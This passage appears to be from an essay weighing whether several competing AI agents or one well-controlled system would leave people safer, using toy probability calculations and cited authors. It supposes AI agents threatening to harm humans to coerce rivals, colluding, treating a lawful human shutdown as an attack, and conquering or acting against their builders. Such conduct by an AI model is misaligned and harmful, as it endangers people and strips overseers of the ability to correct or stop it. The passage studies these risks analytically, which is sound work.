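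The most disturbing possibility is that one agent deliberately threatens humans to coerce another. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. In such a conflict, agent A's most effective threat against agent B would target whatever B values most. If B is aligned, that may be people. Suppose B would lose 20 points if A wrecked B's machines and 80 if A harmed many humans. A's best threat is then to harm the humans, which gives A leverage only because B cares about them.

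If the two agents raced to commit themselves, A might bind itself to carrying out the threat while B bound itself never to give in. People would then suffer even though neither agent wanted that result.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include extreme suffering, as well as extinction, among the dangers that could make a single AI safer. Suppose extinction counts as −100 and a threat that causes vast suffering counts as −10,000. A single agent with a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction has an expected value of −90. Several agents with a 40 per cent chance of causing extinction would have an expected value of −40, but adding a 1 per cent chance of such suffering would lower it to −140. People who don't think any fate could be that much worse than extinction will find this less persuasive.

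### Whether costlier failure is safe to recommend

These harms give reason to doubt Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's confident claim that heavier losses from failed attacks would favour a multipolar outcome without making humans less safe. The claim is most plausible when the attacker bears nearly all of the loss, for example because it forfeits a deposit or its rivals stop trading with it. It is much less plausible for long wars, which they also count among the losses from failure, and for retaliation against infrastructure that people also use. Penalties would protect people better if they also applied to attacks on people, and if AI agents did not treat a lawful shutdown by humans as an attack.

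Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more cautious about increasing the number of AI projects. More projects would narrow the gaps between agents, making it more likely that several survive. But they would also make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AI, and to detect and disable any that appeared.

Suppose each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous agent. The chance that none does is 60 per cent with ten projects and 36 per cent with 20. Now suppose that if a dangerous agent appears, people come through safely half the time with ten projects and 60 per cent of the time with 20, because more agents survive to balance each other. People's overall chance of staying safe is then 80 per cent with ten projects and 74 per cent with 20. More projects can therefore improve people's chances in a crisis but still leave them worse off, because they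 make a crisis more likely.

Other measures could help people even if the number of surviving AIs does not matter. Tools that automatically find and repair software flaws would protect both people's systems and B's. Limiting the resources available to AI projects would slow them and give governments more time to agree on a response.

### The case for a single well-controlled system

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if lasting conflict between AIs is likely enough, people might be safer taking a chance on one system. The thought experiment gives every agent a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, however many there are. But that chance may depend on how carefully people build the agents, so the case for one system doesn't have to assume odds that low.

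A project without rivals could delay release until its system had passed every test, and its safety researchers would have only one system to understand. That system would have no other AI to fight or collude with, and no other AI would threaten people in order to influence it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume, as many others have argued, that developers in a race give up some safety for speed. If careful work raised the chance of alignment to 70 per cent, one system would be slightly safer than ten independent ones with a 10 per cent chance each, even if a single aligned system among the ten were enough to protect people. If people needed three aligned systems among the ten, the single system would be safer with a chance of just over 7 per cent.

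Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's 10 per cent may be too high for a single power that emerges from conquest, and far too low for a system that people have built with care, tested and chosen. Suppose one agent in ten is aligned and, because alignment makes it less capable, is half as likely to win a war as each of the others. The chance that the winner is aligned is then about 5 per cent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that whoever controls such a system could use it to dominate the world. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the system is aligned with its operators and an 80 per cent chance that they use it well, the chance of a good outcome is 56 per cent. That is lower than the 65 per cent for ten independent agents, but higher than the 38 per cent for ten agents when there is an even chance that a shared cause decides their alignment. If the system turned out to be misaligned, the mistake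 would also be harder to correct, because no other AI could resist it.

Racing to build a dominant AI system could be dangerous too, even for the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a misaligned system could act against the country that built it, and that rivals expecting domination might start a war to prevent it. They therefore reject the view, common among supporters of racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. They also doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination. Their objections apply less strongly to a system that several governments agree to build and oversee together, although such an agreement would be hard to reach and enforce.

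Someone who prefers a single well-controlled system could still want AI agents to deter one another in the meantime. Reversing Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's recommendations would mean that agents lose less when their attacks fail. That would help whichever agent was most willing and able to attack, and people would have no say in which one it was.
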